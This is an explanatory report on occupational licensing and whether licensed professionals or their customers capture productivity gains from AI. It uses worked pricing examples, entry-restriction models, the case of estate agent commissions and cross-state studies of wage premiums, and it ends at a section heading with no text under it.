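# Occupational licensing and AI productivity gains: do incumbents or consumers benefit?

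## What a licence restricts and who can gain when licensed work gets cheaper

Occupational licensing laws forbid people to do certain work for pay without the government's permission. In the United States, doctors and lawyers need a licence in every state, electricians in most states and florists in very few. The rules are meant to protect customers from incompetent work, but they also limit how many people can compete to do it. That limit matters more when artificial intelligence (AI) lets licensed professionals do the same work in less time, because it influences whether they or their customers benefit from the time saved.

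Suppose a specialist doctor needs two hours to read a patient's records, examine the patient and write a report. The clinic charges $400 for this assessment. It pays the doctor $100 an hour, spends $100 on rent, staff and other costs, and has $100 left for its owner. The patient pays a fixed $150 and an insurer pays the other $250. The clinic then adopts software that summarises the records and drafts the report, which cuts the assessment to one hour. Five parties could end up with the $100 that the second hour used to cost. The figures are invented, and for simplicity the software is free in every row except the one where its seller takes the gain.

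| Who keeps the $100 | Patient pays | Insurer pays | Doctor earns | Owner keeps | Software seller gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before the software) | $150 | $250 | $200 for two hours | $100 | $0 |
| Doctor | $150 | $250 | $200 for one hour | $100 | $0 |
| Clinic's owner | $150 | $250 | $100 for one hour | $200 | $0 |
| Software seller | $150 | $250 | $100 for one hour | $100 | $100 |
| Insurer | $150 | $150 | $100 for one hour | $100 | $0 |
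| Patient | $50 | $250 | $100 for one hour | $100 | $0 |

*Pass-through* is the share of a fall in cost that reaches the customer as a lower price. It is 100 percent in the patient's row and zero wherever the fee stays at $400. If the insurer takes the saving, the fee falls but the patient pays no less unless premiums come down later. In real cases the saving is split between the rows and is usually smaller. Task-level studies reviewed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) usually found productivity gains of 20 to 60 percent in controlled settings and 15 to 30 percent in most workplace experiments, though with older systems than those on sale in late 2026.

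How a professional charges determines who gets the saving at first. Someone who bills by the hour loses the fee for each hour saved, unless the hourly rate goes up. Someone who charges a fixed fee keeps the saving until a competitor or a large buyer forces the fee down.

Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, is a buyer of that size. For 2026 it cut the amount of doctor's work that it credits to most procedures by 2.5 percent, on the reasoning that technology and experience had probably made the old time estimates too generous, according to *Work RVU Efficiency Adjustment* (2025) from MGMA, an association of medical practice managers. Medicare will repeat the adjustment periodically, according to *CMS Releases CY 2026 PFS and QPP Final Rule* from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). It exempted services that it prices by time, including office visits, according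 to *2026 Physician Fee Schedule Finalized* from CAPC, a palliative care organisation. Medicare probably does not keep most of the money, because the same rule raised the general payment rate, partly through a 0.49 percent adjustment for budget neutrality, the principle that repricing services should not change total spending. The cut is more likely to move pay from doctors who mostly perform procedures to doctors who mostly see patients in the office.

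In most small practices, the owner is also the practitioner. Where they are different people, the limited evidence suggests that the owner gains more. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a study of German tax-advice firms, found that employers expected financial gains from automation but did not plan to raise wages by nearly as much. These were only expectations and plans, but the study also cites research on architects and engineers whose prices were fixed. When those prices rose unexpectedly by 10 percent, owners' net income rose by 8 percent and employees' wages did not rise.

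### Licence, certification and registration

A *licence* is legal permission from a government body that a person must have to do a given kind of work for pay. Under *certification*, anyone may do the work, but only people who have met the standard may call themselves certified. *Registration* requires practitioners to give the state their name, address and services before they start, but not to prove any training. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), which sets out these levels, warns that the names mislead. A "certified nurse aide" in an American nursing home needs the certificate to work there, so it is a licence. The chartered financial analyst credential is a true certificate, as Nunn notes in *Occupational Licensing and American Workers* (2016), because employers value it but the law typically does not require it.

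Alabama has regulated interior designers in two ways, according to *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States* (Thornton and Timmons, 2015). From 1982 anyone could design interiors, but only people with the required education and experience could use the title. In 2001 the legislature required the credential to do the work at all. A state court struck that law down three years later, and Alabama went back to protecting the title. Under that system, called certification, an untrained designer with good software can sell the same service at a lower price, and customers decide whether the missing title matters. Under licensing, customers don't have that choice because the untrained designer can't legally do the work.

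### Four restrictions

People speak of "licensing" as one thing, but it bundles together four kinds of rule, and each affects the clinic's $100 differently.

Entry rules set the schooling, exams and fees that a newcomer needs, and they vary widely. By Nunn's count, a cosmetology licence took 233 days to obtain in New York in 2016 and 490 in Iowa. A cap on training places can matter more than the length of the course. The economists Joshua Gottlieb and Sean Nicholson, quoted in the Conversable Economist blog post *Occupational Licensing* (2026), point out that the US population grew by 50 percent between 1980 and 2025, while first-year places in traditional medical schools grew by 34 percent. In 2025 those schools had 2.3 applicants for every place. For the clinic, entry rules determine whether another doctor with the same software can open next door and charge $300.

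A nurse practitioner (a nurse with advanced training) might also compete with the doctor by doing the assessment with the same software for less, or the software company might sell it directly to the patient. Licensing can block both by reserving tasks for licence holders. Each licence has a *scope of practice*, the list of tasks its holder may do and under whose supervision, and anyone who does a reserved task without the licence commits unauthorised practice. Boards can read these lists broadly. Rebecca Allensworth, a law professor, described a Tennessee case in Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025). The state's alarm installers' board decided that a programmer who sold face-recognition software to schools and hospitals was close enough to an alarm installer to need a licence, and he lost his business while trying to get one. Some legislatures now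 explicitly bar AI from certain tasks. Seven states ban AI therapy chatbots, by Ruder's count in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026). A California regulator has also questioned the use of AI in other licensed services, as PYMNTS reported in *California Tests Whether AI Can Cross Professional Licensing Lines* (2026).

Rules on supervision and personal review set a minimum time for the work. If the law requires a doctor to spend forty minutes with each patient, no software can make the assessment shorter than that. Medicare now permanently lets a doctor give "direct supervision" by live video, according to *CMS Issues Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* from ACOI, an association of osteopathic internists, so one doctor can oversee staff without being in the building. A signature requirement with no minimum time is looser still, because the licence holder must remain involved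 but nearly all the labour can be eliminated.

Ownership rules limit who may hold shares or votes in a professional firm. They bar a software company from buying a law firm, cutting its fees and taking the profit, so the company has to sell its product to firms that lawyers own instead. The European Commission's *Study on the impact of regulatory environment on digital automation* (2021) found such limits for lawyers in eleven of the twelve EU countries it covered, compared with four for accountants and three for engineers. The limits may protect professionals' independence from investors, but they also cut firms off from outside money, and larger firms were more likely to automate.

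Published indices usually add these rules together. The European Commission's *taking stock of and updating the reform recommendations* (2021) scores countries from zero to six on reserved activities, qualifications, other entry conditions and the conduct of the business. The score is useful for ranking countries but doesn't show which rule is responsible for a given effect. The Commission's automation study breaks regulation into twenty-one restrictions. None concerns supervision, which may matter most once AI does the drafting.

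Restrictions can also prevent the saving altogether. In the automation study's survey of 8,157 architects, engineers, accountants and lawyers, those who saw more regulatory obstacles were less likely to have started automating. For lawyers, rules reserving certain activities for licensed professionals were a clear obstacle. This is weak evidence that the restrictions cause less automation, because the survey measured opinions of the rules and not the rules themselves. Also, among professionals who had already started automating, those who had automated the most reported more obstacles.

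### How common licences are and how long they last

In 2025, 21.6 percent of employed Americans held a licence and another 2.5 percent held only a certification, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. The licensed share was around 5 percent in the 1950s and stayed roughly level from 2016 to 2025, as Cramer and Nunn (2025) show in *What new data tell us about the growth of occupational licensure*. A separate Bureau survey, which asks what a job requires rather than what a worker holds, put the share at 19.1 percent in 2023. Licences are concentrated in fields where AI firms hope to sell. Among health practitioners and technicians, 71.3 percent have one, as do 59.8 percent of legal workers, compared with 6.4 percent of computing and mathematical workers. R Street, a free-market think tank, also estimates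 in *How Occupational Licensing Requirements Affect Access to Middle-Skills Pathways* (2026) that more than half of middle-skill jobs need a licence.

Once a state licenses an occupation, it almost never stops. Cramer and Nunn report that between 1950 and 2020, a licensed occupation was still licensed the following year 99.9 percent of the time. At that rate, about 98 in 100 licences would survive twenty years. Thornton and Timmons found only eight repeals in four decades, several of them in occupations with few practitioners to object. Virginia had four naturopaths when it stopped licensing them, and Minnesota had fewer than a hundred watchmakers. Alabama dropped its barber licence in 1983 and brought it back in 2013. Repeals then became much more frequent, with Edward Timmons, writing for Econlib, counting 35 between 2015 and 2020, more than four times the total for the previous four decades.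 Even so, doctors and lawyers can expect their licences to outlast several generations of software, and any loosening is more likely to come through changes to scope of practice or supervision than through repeal.

### The case for licensing and the case against it

A central argument for licensing is that customers often cannot judge a practitioner's competence, a problem economists call asymmetric information. Nunn contrasts a tailor, whose hemming anyone can judge, with a surgeon, whose incompetence a patient may discover only after serious harm. Certificates and online reviews give customers more information but do not keep bad practitioners out. Nebraska's guidelines, which the National Governors Association quotes, favour a licence where the potential harm is large, practitioners work without close supervision, the scope of the work is easy to define and people do not ordinarily do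 the tasks themselves. Some historical evidence also supports licensing. According to Econlib, a few studies of doctors and midwives in the early twentieth century found that it lowered mortality. AI could strengthen the argument, because patients who cannot judge a doctor's report would be equally unable to judge one that AI drafted.

Critics counter that the rules shield practitioners from competition and that practitioners largely run them. Working members of the trade make up the largest group on licensing boards, and many board members have financial ties to the schools that applicants must attend, according to Econlib. Milton Friedman devoted a chapter of *Capitalism and Freedom* to the subject in 1962, and the Hoover Institution's *The Licensing Racket, And How To Fix It* discusses this history. Friedman complained that licensing offers customers a Cadillac or nothing, and those who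 cannot afford the Cadillac go without or do the job themselves. Modern studies often find that licensing improves quality little, while licensed workers earn somewhat more than comparable unlicensed ones.

Some of that extra pay may be *rent*, meaning pay or profit above what is needed to keep a person or firm in the work. If the doctor would keep working for $100 an hour and now gets $200, the second $100 is rent. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that AI will enlarge these rents because the supply of credentials holds the price up while the cost of producing the work collapses. This is an argument rather than a finding, and one step in it is doubtful because a doctor who needs half the time per assessment can see twice as many patients, so the supply of assessments can grow even if the number of doctors does not. Whether the fee falls then depends largely on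 how many more people want an assessment and whether doctors compete for them.

### Four measures, one check and the kinds of evidence

Four measures together show where a gain has gone: the price paid, practitioners' earnings, the number of people served, and the technology owner's margin, which is the software's price minus the cost of supplying it. Any one of them alone can mislead. For example, if the clinic has a long waiting list and keeps its fee at $400, a doctor who now does eight assessments in an eight-hour day instead of four sees four more patients a day, even though the fee hasn't fallen. For insured services, the price has to include what the insurer pays as well as the patient's share. Earnings should be measured per hour, and separately for owners and employees. A doctor who still earns $200 per assessment, but now takes one hour instead of two, has doubled the hourly rate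 while the pay per patient is unchanged. The software seller's margin is the hardest to observe because companies seldom publish it for a single product, so the subscription price is a rough stand-in.

All four need to be checked against changes in quality. If the assessment takes an hour because the doctor skims the draft and signs it, the patient gets a worse service, and the lower fee overstates the gain. Patients also benefit when they get a more accurate report at the old price, but price data don't show that gain.

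Each kind of evidence answers only part of this question. Economic models show how the split of gains between licence holders and consumers depends on assumptions, such as a cap on entry, but not which assumptions hold. Studies that compare states with and without licensing for an occupation estimate average effects on pay and prices. As Nunn cautioned in slides for the Wisconsin legislature, this method does not work for occupations that every state licenses, which include doctors and lawyers. Studies of changes in law come closest to showing cause, because they can follow the same occupation before and after in places that changed the rule and places that did not, but each study covers only one rule in one trade.

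For earlier automation in conveyancing (the legal work of transferring property), tax preparation and pharmacy, there are decades of data on prices and earnings, though many other things also changed over that time. Court and legislative records show who fought for which restriction but contain little about what customers then paid. Trials of AI measure the minutes it saves under known conditions. Market data can add what firms charge, but AI tools are so new that most fees have had little time to adjust.

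## Models of who keeps a productivity gain when entry is restricted

Suppose a licensing board keeps the number of practitioners constant by admitting only enough newcomers each year to replace those who retire. Then AI doubles the number of cases each practitioner can handle. In the simplest model, practitioners share the gain with their customers, and the split depends on the *demand elasticity*, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent.

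### A cap on the number of practitioners

Take 1,000 doctors who own their practices, work eight hours a day, compete with one another on price and have no costs except their own time. Each completes four assessments a day at $400, which brings in $1,600. Call the number of doctors N and the number of assessments each completes A, so that together they supply A × N a day. Patients buy D × P^(−s), where P is the fee, s is the demand elasticity and D stands for the size of the market. The fee settles where patients want exactly as many assessments as the doctors supply:

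D × P^(−s) = A × N

P = (D ÷ (A × N))^(1/s)

Because D and N don't change, the fee P is proportional to A^(−1/s), and a doctor's daily revenue, P × A, is proportional to A^(1 − 1/s).

The table applies this to software that raises A from four to eight. In the last two columns, there is no cap, and anyone who could earn more as a doctor than in other work can become one, assuming a doctor could earn $1,600 a day in other work.

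| Demand elasticity | Fee with a cap | Daily takings with a cap | Fee with open entry | Doctors with open entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before the software) | $400 | $1,600 | $400 | 1,000 |
| 2 | $283 (−29%) | $2,263 (+41%) | $200 (−50%) | 2,000 |
| 1 | $200 (−50%) | $1,600 (no change) | $200 (−50%) | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | $100 (−75%) | $800 (−50%) | $200 (−50%) | 707 |

With open entry, doctors enter or leave the market until each doctor's takings return to $1,600. At eight assessments per doctor, the fee falls by half to $200, regardless of the elasticity of demand. The elasticity only determines how many doctors are needed.

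Even with a cap on the number of doctors, patients pay a lower fee in every row, because each doctor now has four spare hours and cuts the fee to fill them. At an elasticity of 2, the doctors together take in about $663,000 more a day, and patients gain the same amount from lower fees and extra assessments. The doctors' share of the total gain is 1 − 1/s, where s is the elasticity, so they get three quarters of it at an elasticity of 4 and none at an elasticity of 1. To keep all of it, they would need more than the cap, such as an agreement not to cut fees or a waiting list long enough to fill the spare hours at $400.

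When the elasticity is below 1, the doctors lose. People who need one property transfer or one tax return don't buy two because the price has halved, so working faster mostly leaves practitioners with idle hours and leads them to undercut each other. At an elasticity of 0.5, the fee falls to $100, which is lower than under open entry. If doctors could earn $1,600 elsewhere, some would leave over the following years and the fee would rise back to $200. But if the licence had been giving them a large rent and their best alternative paid only $800, nobody would leave and patients would keep the full 75 percent cut.

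### Changing one assumption at a time

A rule that sets a minimum time per case limits A. If the minimum is two hours per assessment, A stays at four and nobody gains, except perhaps through a better report. If it is 80 minutes, A can rise from four to six, and at an elasticity of 2 the fee falls by 18 percent instead of 29.

The model also assumes that doctors compete. Suppose instead that the clinic from the first section, which charges $400 per assessment and has costs of $300, is the only one in town. Suppose too that each dollar off the fee brings in the same number of extra patients (a straight-line demand curve), and that nobody would pay more than $500. The clinic's profit is highest when its fee is halfway between its cost and the highest price anyone would pay, which is $400 before the software. When the software cuts the cost to $200, the best fee falls to $350, so the clinic passes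 on half of the saving. It cuts the fee because the extra patients bring in more profit than it loses by charging its existing patients $50 less.

The figure of one half depends on assuming a straight-line demand curve. If demand instead had a constant elasticity of 4, the clinic's most profitable fee would always be four thirds of its cost, and the fee would fall from $400 to $267, which is more than the $100 saving. Customers can therefore get much of the benefit even from a local monopoly, but economists rarely know the shape of the demand curve well enough to say which case applies.

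Insurance weakens the link between the fee and demand. A patient who pays a fixed $150 has no reason to look for a clinic that charges the insurer less, so cutting the fee brings the doctor no extra patients. The fee then depends on what the insurer will pay. If it stays at $400, a doctor with a waiting list doubles their revenue to $3,200 a day, and a doctor without one earns the same $1,600 in half the hours. A cut to $200 gives the saving to the insurer.

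The model so far assumes the software is free. A seller without rivals can charge almost the whole saving, leaving no reason for the fee to fall. Doctors under a cap can do even worse. Once the others have adopted the software and the fee is $283, a doctor without it still completes four assessments and takes in $1,131 a day, while a doctor with it takes in $2,263. The seller can charge up to the difference of $1,131 a day. At that price, doctors earn 29 percent less than before the software existed, though patients keep the lower fee. Competition between software companies would return most of this money to the doctors. A company that controls a system everybody must use is in a much stronger position. The electronic settlement platform in Australian conveyancing, for example, kept part of the saving.

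### When AI also lets more people do the work

These calculations assume the licensing board sets the number of practitioners. Where no licence is required, AI could change that number too, because a person with good software may need less training to do the job. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, model both the productivity gain and the easier entry. In their model, each worker has a level of expertise and can choose any occupation whose minimum they meet. AI makes practitioners faster, which raises their pay if demand is elastic. It also lowers the minimum, so more people qualify and competition lowers pay. For example, software might let paralegals (legal assistants without a law licence) take on parts of drafting that lawyers used to do.

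For small changes the model reduces to one equation. In simplified notation:

change in pay ≈ ((s − 1) × G − E) ÷ (s + h)

G is the productivity gain in percent, and E is the percentage by which newly qualified people would enlarge the occupation if its pay stayed the same. The elasticity s has the same meaning as before, and h measures how strongly the number of practitioners responds to pay. If E and h are both zero, the equation reduces to the capped model above, in which pay moves with A^(1 − 1/s).

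To estimate G and E, the two economists took 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations from a US government database and had a language model, GPT-5.2, rate how much training each task requires with and without AI help. With AI help, the share of tasks rated as requiring high expertise (the fourth of five levels) fell from 30 percent to 8.4 percent. They estimate that in the average occupation, AI saves 17 percent of working time and makes an additional 11 percent of the workforce eligible. Nearly 30 percent of the workforce becomes eligible to be a university teaching assistant and almost nobody becomes eligible to be an aerospace engineer, although AI can automate a similar share of tasks in both jobs.

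They then solved the full model by computer to see what happens to the spread of pay between occupations.

| Scenario | Pay at the 90th percentile, as a multiple of median pay | Variance of log pay (higher means more unequal) |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2.08 | 0.201 |
| AI only makes more people eligible | 1.95 | 0.187 |
| AI only makes work faster | 2.36 | 0.253 |
| Both | 2.20 | 0.230 |

Inequality rises because the productivity gains outweigh the effect of easier entry. AI saves the most time in high-paid occupations, while few workers are close enough to the very highest expertise levels to enter when those levels drop. These figures depend on the language model's ratings, which are hard to check. They also leave out displacement, where firms replace workers with software. When Hosseini and Lichtinger added displacement, the effect on inequality ranged from a large increase to a decrease,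 depending on assumptions that nobody can yet measure well.

A second version of the model simulates workers retraining over many years, with easier entry but no productivity gain. In the long run, the number of lawyers, judges and related workers rises by 136 percent, and their pay falls by about 17 percent. In the group that includes doctors, nurses and pharmacists, pay falls by less than 1 percent. Pay in many low-wage service jobs rises by 1 to 5 percent because workers leave for better jobs. Half of the reduction in inequality occurs within five years and 80 percent within nine.

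A paralegal with excellent software still can't practise law, because the state requires a law degree and an exam, and AI doesn't shorten either. A binding licence therefore sets E to zero. If an occupation without such a licence employs 1 percent of all workers and attracts 1 percent of the people who newly qualify, it would grow by 11 percent on the average figures above, so E is 11 and G is 17. Hosseini and Lichtinger use an elasticity of 5, and we can set h to 1 for illustration.

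| Who can enter | Calculation | Change in pay |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone whom AI makes capable of the work | (4 × 17 − 11) ÷ 6 | +9.5% |
| Only people who already qualified without AI (E = 0) | (4 × 17) ÷ 6 | +11.3% |
| Nobody, because the board fixes the number (E = 0, h = 0) | (4 × 17) ÷ 5 | +13.6% |

This last step is an inference from the model, not a result reported in the paper. The model includes licensing only as part of the cost of entering an occupation. In the version with retraining, that cost falls in proportion as AI shortens the retraining, but real licensing requirements don't shrink this way. The prediction of 136 percent more lawyers therefore describes what could happen if states also relaxed their rules as AI shortened retraining.

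The benefit to incumbents depends heavily on the elasticity. At 1.5, which is within economists' usual estimates for substitution between skilled and unskilled workers, pay in the fully closed profession rises by 5.7 percent instead of 13.6. The model also assumes that the elasticity is above 1, which excludes the case where a closed profession loses from its own productivity gains. The licence matters little in the most specialised jobs, where hardly anyone else would qualify anyway, and most in the well-paid jobs one level down, which many people could learn to do with AI. The people kept out of those jobs compete for lower-paid work instead, so part of the incumbents' extra pay comes at the expense of people who earn less.

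### Why a high-paid task is a target for automation

Licences can also affect which tasks firms automate. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, model an economy in which some tasks pay workers a rent, which can come from licensing requirements, bargaining, social norms or employers paying extra to motivate staff. Employers use a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper, and the worker's cost includes the rent. So if technology makes a random selection of tasks possible to automate, employers will automate the high-rent ones first, because they save the most there.

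Suppose a doctor could earn $100 an hour in unlicensed work, and the licence raises this to $150. Software can do the same hour of work for $120. The clinic saves $30 by switching, but the doctor loses $50, and society now spends $120 on work the doctor could have done at a real cost of $100. The clinic switches only because of the $50 rent from the licence, and would have kept the doctor at $100. In the usual argument about automation, by contrast, a cheaper method always makes the economy as a whole richer, even if some workers lose.

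The economists estimate that this happened on a large scale in the United States between 1980 and 2016. Automation moved workers out of jobs that paid about 35 percent more than they could earn elsewhere, and the loss of these rents cancelled 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation. Wage losses were largest between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay within a group of similar workers, where one would expect to find the good jobs. But the data cover rents from all sources, and much of the automation affected factory and office workers without a college degree, so the estimates are little guide to how large the effect would be for lawyers or doctors.

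A licence differs from most other sources of rent because it can also block automation. A factory worker's high wage gives the employer a reason to buy a robot, and usually no law prevents the purchase. Entry rules raise a doctor's pay, which gives a clinic the same reason to automate, but scope-of-practice rules may reserve the task for licence holders and forbid software from doing it at all, as in the seven states that ban AI therapy chatbots. When the law reserves only the final signature, licence holders still earn the rent by signing.

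The incentive to automate also depends on who owns the clinic. An employer gains by eliminating the rent it pays a doctor, but a doctor who owns the clinic would be eliminating their own. The owner will use software to see more patients instead, so pressure on the rent has to come from outside, for example from a company that sells assessments directly to patients. The model also assumes fixed rents, which fits a salary in a long contract better than the fee of a competing practitioner. That fee would fall as software became cheaper, reducing the incentive to automate.

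### Estate agents: rigid prices and easy entry

In all these models somebody gains, but the example of US estate agents shows how a gain can disappear. Agents need a licence, but it is relatively easy to get. For decades they charged about 6 percent of the sale price, usually split evenly between the seller's agent and the buyer's. When house prices double, so does the commission, although selling a house for $400,000 takes hardly more work than selling it for $200,000. For the agent this is like a productivity gain, since each hour of work earns more.

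Autor's *Applied Competitive Analysis*, a set of MIT lecture notes, models real estate agents who charge a fixed 6 percent commission. Total commissions are 6 percent of the value of the houses sold, and an agent's average pay is that total divided by the number of agents. If house prices double and nobody enters, each agent's pay doubles at the expense of home sellers, which is only a transfer. But the higher pay attracts people from other jobs, so more agents divide the same number of sales. Newcomers would normally compete by charging less, which would benefit sellers. The fixed commission prevents this, so they spend their time looking for clients, and the economy loses what they would have produced in their old jobs.

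*Can Free Entry be Inefficient?* (Hsieh and Moretti, 2003) tested this by comparing US cities. Where house prices rose, agents became a larger share of the workforce, each sold fewer houses per hour worked, and their real pay stayed the same. *The Tragedy of the Commission* (Hsieh, 2005), a presentation submitted to the US Department of Justice, illustrated the result with Boston and Minneapolis. In 1990 the average house cost $200,000 in Boston and $100,000 in Minneapolis. A Boston agent sold 3.3 houses a year and a Minneapolis agent 6.6, so at a 6 percent commission each brought in $39,600. In 1980, when houses cost $100,000 in both cities, Boston agents sold six each and Minneapolis agents seven.

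Across 282 metropolitan areas, Hsieh estimated agents' total earnings in 1990 at $16 billion and the waste at $8.2 billion. The extra agents spent more of their time cold calling, canvassing door to door, and handing out free pumpkins and notepads printed with their photographs.

Agents in expensive cities probably weren't doing much more for each client, because buyers there spent only slightly more time searching and houses sold faster. Still, Hsieh and Moretti could not rule out that these agents provided a better service. *Real Estate Agent Earnings and Local Housing Prices* (Hirsch, Macpherson and Qu, 2022) found that agents did slightly better. In surveys from 1996 to 2021, agents earned about 3 percent more where houses cost 10 percent more, but other workers in those places also earned about 2 percent more, which leaves agents a premium of only about 1 percent. The number of agents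 rose from about 400,000 in the mid-1990s to more than 600,000 at the height of the housing boom, fell to 421,000 in 2012 and reached 686,000 in 2019.

Lower commissions would have helped customers much more than extra agents did. In *The Costs of Free Entry*, Barwick and Pathak (2015) simulated Greater Boston's real estate market and estimated that if the commission were halved, each remaining agent would sell 73 percent more houses and consumers would gain about $2 billion. Restricting entry without lowering the commission would also have reduced the waste from having too many agents, but the gain would have gone to existing agents.

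Starting in the 2000s, websites such as Zillow and Redfin let buyers search for houses themselves, which had been a large part of what an agent offered, but commissions fell only slightly. Banerjee and Paciorek (2025), in *Commissions and Omissions*, studied about 45 million listings and found that the average rate for the buyer's agent fell from about 3 percent in the late 1990s to about 2.7 percent. Rising house prices explain more than half of this decline, since agents will accept a lower percentage of a larger sum. The websites and all other factors account for at most about 0.1 percentage points. Median house prices almost doubled in real terms, so the buyer's agent's real fee on a typical house rose by as much as 80 percent.

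One reason is that agents could punish a discount. Sellers advertised the buyer's agent's commission in the shared listings database, so agents could see which sellers offered less and steer clients away from their houses. Research that Banerjee and Paciorek cite found that houses with lower commissions took longer to sell and were less likely to sell at all. Many customers also didn't know they could negotiate. In recent surveys, almost half of buyers and sellers did not know what their agent earned.

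In March 2024 the National Association of Realtors, the agents' trade body, settled several antitrust lawsuits for $418 million and agreed to change these rules. Sellers' agents may no longer advertise the buyer's agent's commission in the database, sellers no longer have to pay both agents, and buyers must agree to their own agent's fee in writing. In one economic model, fully separating the two fees and letting the market set each one would cut commissions by at least half.

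So far commissions have not fallen. The average commission for buyers' agents was 2.36 percent when the rules took effect in the third quarter of 2024 and 2.42 percent a year later, about where it stood before the settlement, according to Redfin's *The Average Buyer’s Agent Commission has Risen Slightly Since New NAR Rules* (2025). Redfin attributes the small rise to a slow housing market, which gave buyers more bargaining power, so they could presumably get sellers to cover the fee. Commissions were still slightly higher in June 2026 than when the rules began, according to Acosta's *Two Years After the Commission Shakeup, Real Estate Fees Went Up* (2026), although its publisher, Offerpad, buys houses directly from owners and has an interest in making agents look expensive. An appeals court affirmed the settlement in August 2026 (Williams, *Appeals Court Affirms NAR Settlement, Effectively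 Ending Commission Lawsuit Saga*, 2026), so the new rules will still be in place when sales pick up and sellers have less reason to pay the buyer's agent. That will be a fairer test of whether commissions can fall.

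## Comparing states: what licences do to pay, prices and employment

An estate agent's licence is easy enough to get that newcomers competed away most of the gain from rising house prices. Many other licences take a year or more of training, and their holders earn noticeably more. Economists can estimate how much more by comparing states, because each American state decides which occupations to license. For example, dental assistants need a licence in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin, and dispensing opticians, who supply glasses prescribed by someone else, need one in Texas but not in Louisiana.

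Comparing only opticians' pay in the two states would be misleading if one state pays everybody more. If opticians earn 20 percent more in Texas than in Louisiana, and workers in other occupations earn 5 percent more (the figures are invented), the estimated effect of the licence is the remaining 15 points. Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, made this adjusted comparison for hundreds of occupations at once, using a government survey of 624,723 workers from 2015 to 2018. State laws define jobs more narrowly than the survey does (some states license eyebrow threading separately), so Kleiner and Soltas measured licensing by the share of workers in each occupation and state who said they held a government licence. They then estimated the effect of raising that share from zero to 100 percent.

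The method assumes that states which license an occupation don't differ in some other way that specifically affects that occupation. If Texas opticians were well organised, for example, they might have won both a licensing law and higher pay, and the estimated effect of the licence would include all of that extra pay. Kleiner and Soltas concede that they don't fully know why states make different licensing choices. When they allowed for union membership, private certification and the mix of jobs and people in each state, the estimated effect on wages stayed between 12 and 17 percent.

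The survey answers are another weak point, since only 66 percent of licensed practical nurses, who all need a licence, said they had one. Kleiner and Soltas calculate that correcting for such errors would shrink their estimates by at most 30 percent.

### Fewer practitioners, paid more

In their main estimate, licensing an occupation raises its hourly wage by 15 percent and each worker's hours by 3 percent, and cuts the number of people doing the job by 29 percent. Newcomers start work about 1.1 years later but spend only 0.4 more years in formal education, because much of the required training takes place outside it. The number of workers aged 25 or younger falls by almost half.

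Licensing mostly deters people who would not have stayed in the occupation for long. Employment falls by 51 percent among the demographic groups most likely to switch occupations, in which about one worker in five switches each year, but it hardly changes in the half of the workforce least likely to switch. A licence is useless in another occupation and often in another state, so only people who expect to stay for years can recover the cost of getting one.

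Studies of who enters an occupation also find that licensing keeps workers out. The Boston Fed's *Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility* estimated that licensing reduced a worker's chance of entering an occupation by 24 percent, with no significant effect on leaving. Fees and minimum requirements for education and age accounted for most of the drop in entry. Boesch, Lim and Nunn (2023), in *Occupational licensing as a barrier to entry for immigrants*, found that licensing cuts the employment of foreign-born workers in an occupation by nearly 20 percent.

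### How large the wage premium is

The *wage premium* is how much more licensed workers earn than comparable unlicensed workers. The 15 percent premium in Kleiner and Soltas matches an older estimate in *The Prevalence and Effects of Occupational Licensing* (Kleiner and Krueger, 2010), which found the premium to be about as large as the one for union members. *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) combined surveys from 44 countries and found a premium of 6 to 19 percent, depending on the method.

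Many of these estimates compare individuals, and people who get licences may be more able or ambitious than those who don't. Customers may also pay extra for a licence holder's reputation. *Analyzing the Labor Market Outcomes of Occupational Licensing* (Gittleman, Klee and Kleiner, 2015) left open whether the extra pay comes from reputation or from restricted supply. Kleiner and Soltas remove part of this problem by comparing whole occupations instead of individual licence holders.

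The economist Samuel Dodini compared similar workers on opposite sides of state borders and found a smaller premium of about 8 percent, according to Reason's *Study Finds Occupational Licensing Laws Depress Wages in Other Industries*. Dodini (2024) also found evidence that a licence lowers pay in similar jobs that don't need one. If barbers need a licence and waiters don't, restaurants can pay waiters less without worrying that they will leave to cut hair. Part of the pay gap between barbers and waiters then comes from waiters earning less. Kleiner and Soltas consider such spillovers trivial because the people a licence keeps out spread across some 2,500 combinations of occupation and state. But the effect could be concentrated in jobs that draw on the same pool of workers, as barbering and waiting tables may.

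*How State Occupational Licenses Affect Jobs and Salaries* (Makridis and McLaughlin, 2024) measures how strict the rules are instead of whether a licence exists. It counts words such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited" in state regulations from 2017 to 2022 and uses software to assign each passage to an occupational group. The measure is crude. In the paper's own example, a rule about plumbing apprentices in Idaho counts as six restrictions, including one from a sentence saying that no exam is required.

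One study found that 10 percent more restrictions go with 0.33 percent higher wages and 0.44 percent fewer jobs. Its abstract gives 3.3 and 4.4 percent, ten times the figures in its results table. At the correct rate, doubling the restrictions would raise wages by about 2 percent and cut jobs by about 3 percent. The data cover six years, but the rules for any one occupation changed too little for a before-and-after comparison. The estimate therefore mostly compares different occupations in the same state, such as construction and office work, which differ in many ways besides their regulations. The result supports the direction of Kleiner and Soltas's findings but not their size.

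Comparisons between countries provide even weaker evidence. Hartley and Kleiner found that about 14 percent of Danish workers and 42.5 percent of Indian workers need a licence, and that countries with more licensing tend to be poorer and worse governed. They present this as a correlation with several possible explanations, including that poorly governed countries add licences to try to improve quality. Germany is rich and well governed, yet almost a third of its workers need a licence. Hartley and Kleiner note, however, that German licensing is part of a much older apprenticeship system.

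In Marginal Revolution's *Occupational Licensing Around the World* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the Indian figure. The survey counts people who hold a licence and say their job requires one, but not those who say their job requires one and don't have it. Many people in India work illegally, so including them would raise the figure further. Some respondents may also say no licence is required because few of their colleagues have one.

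### Why entrants lose from a licence that raises their pay

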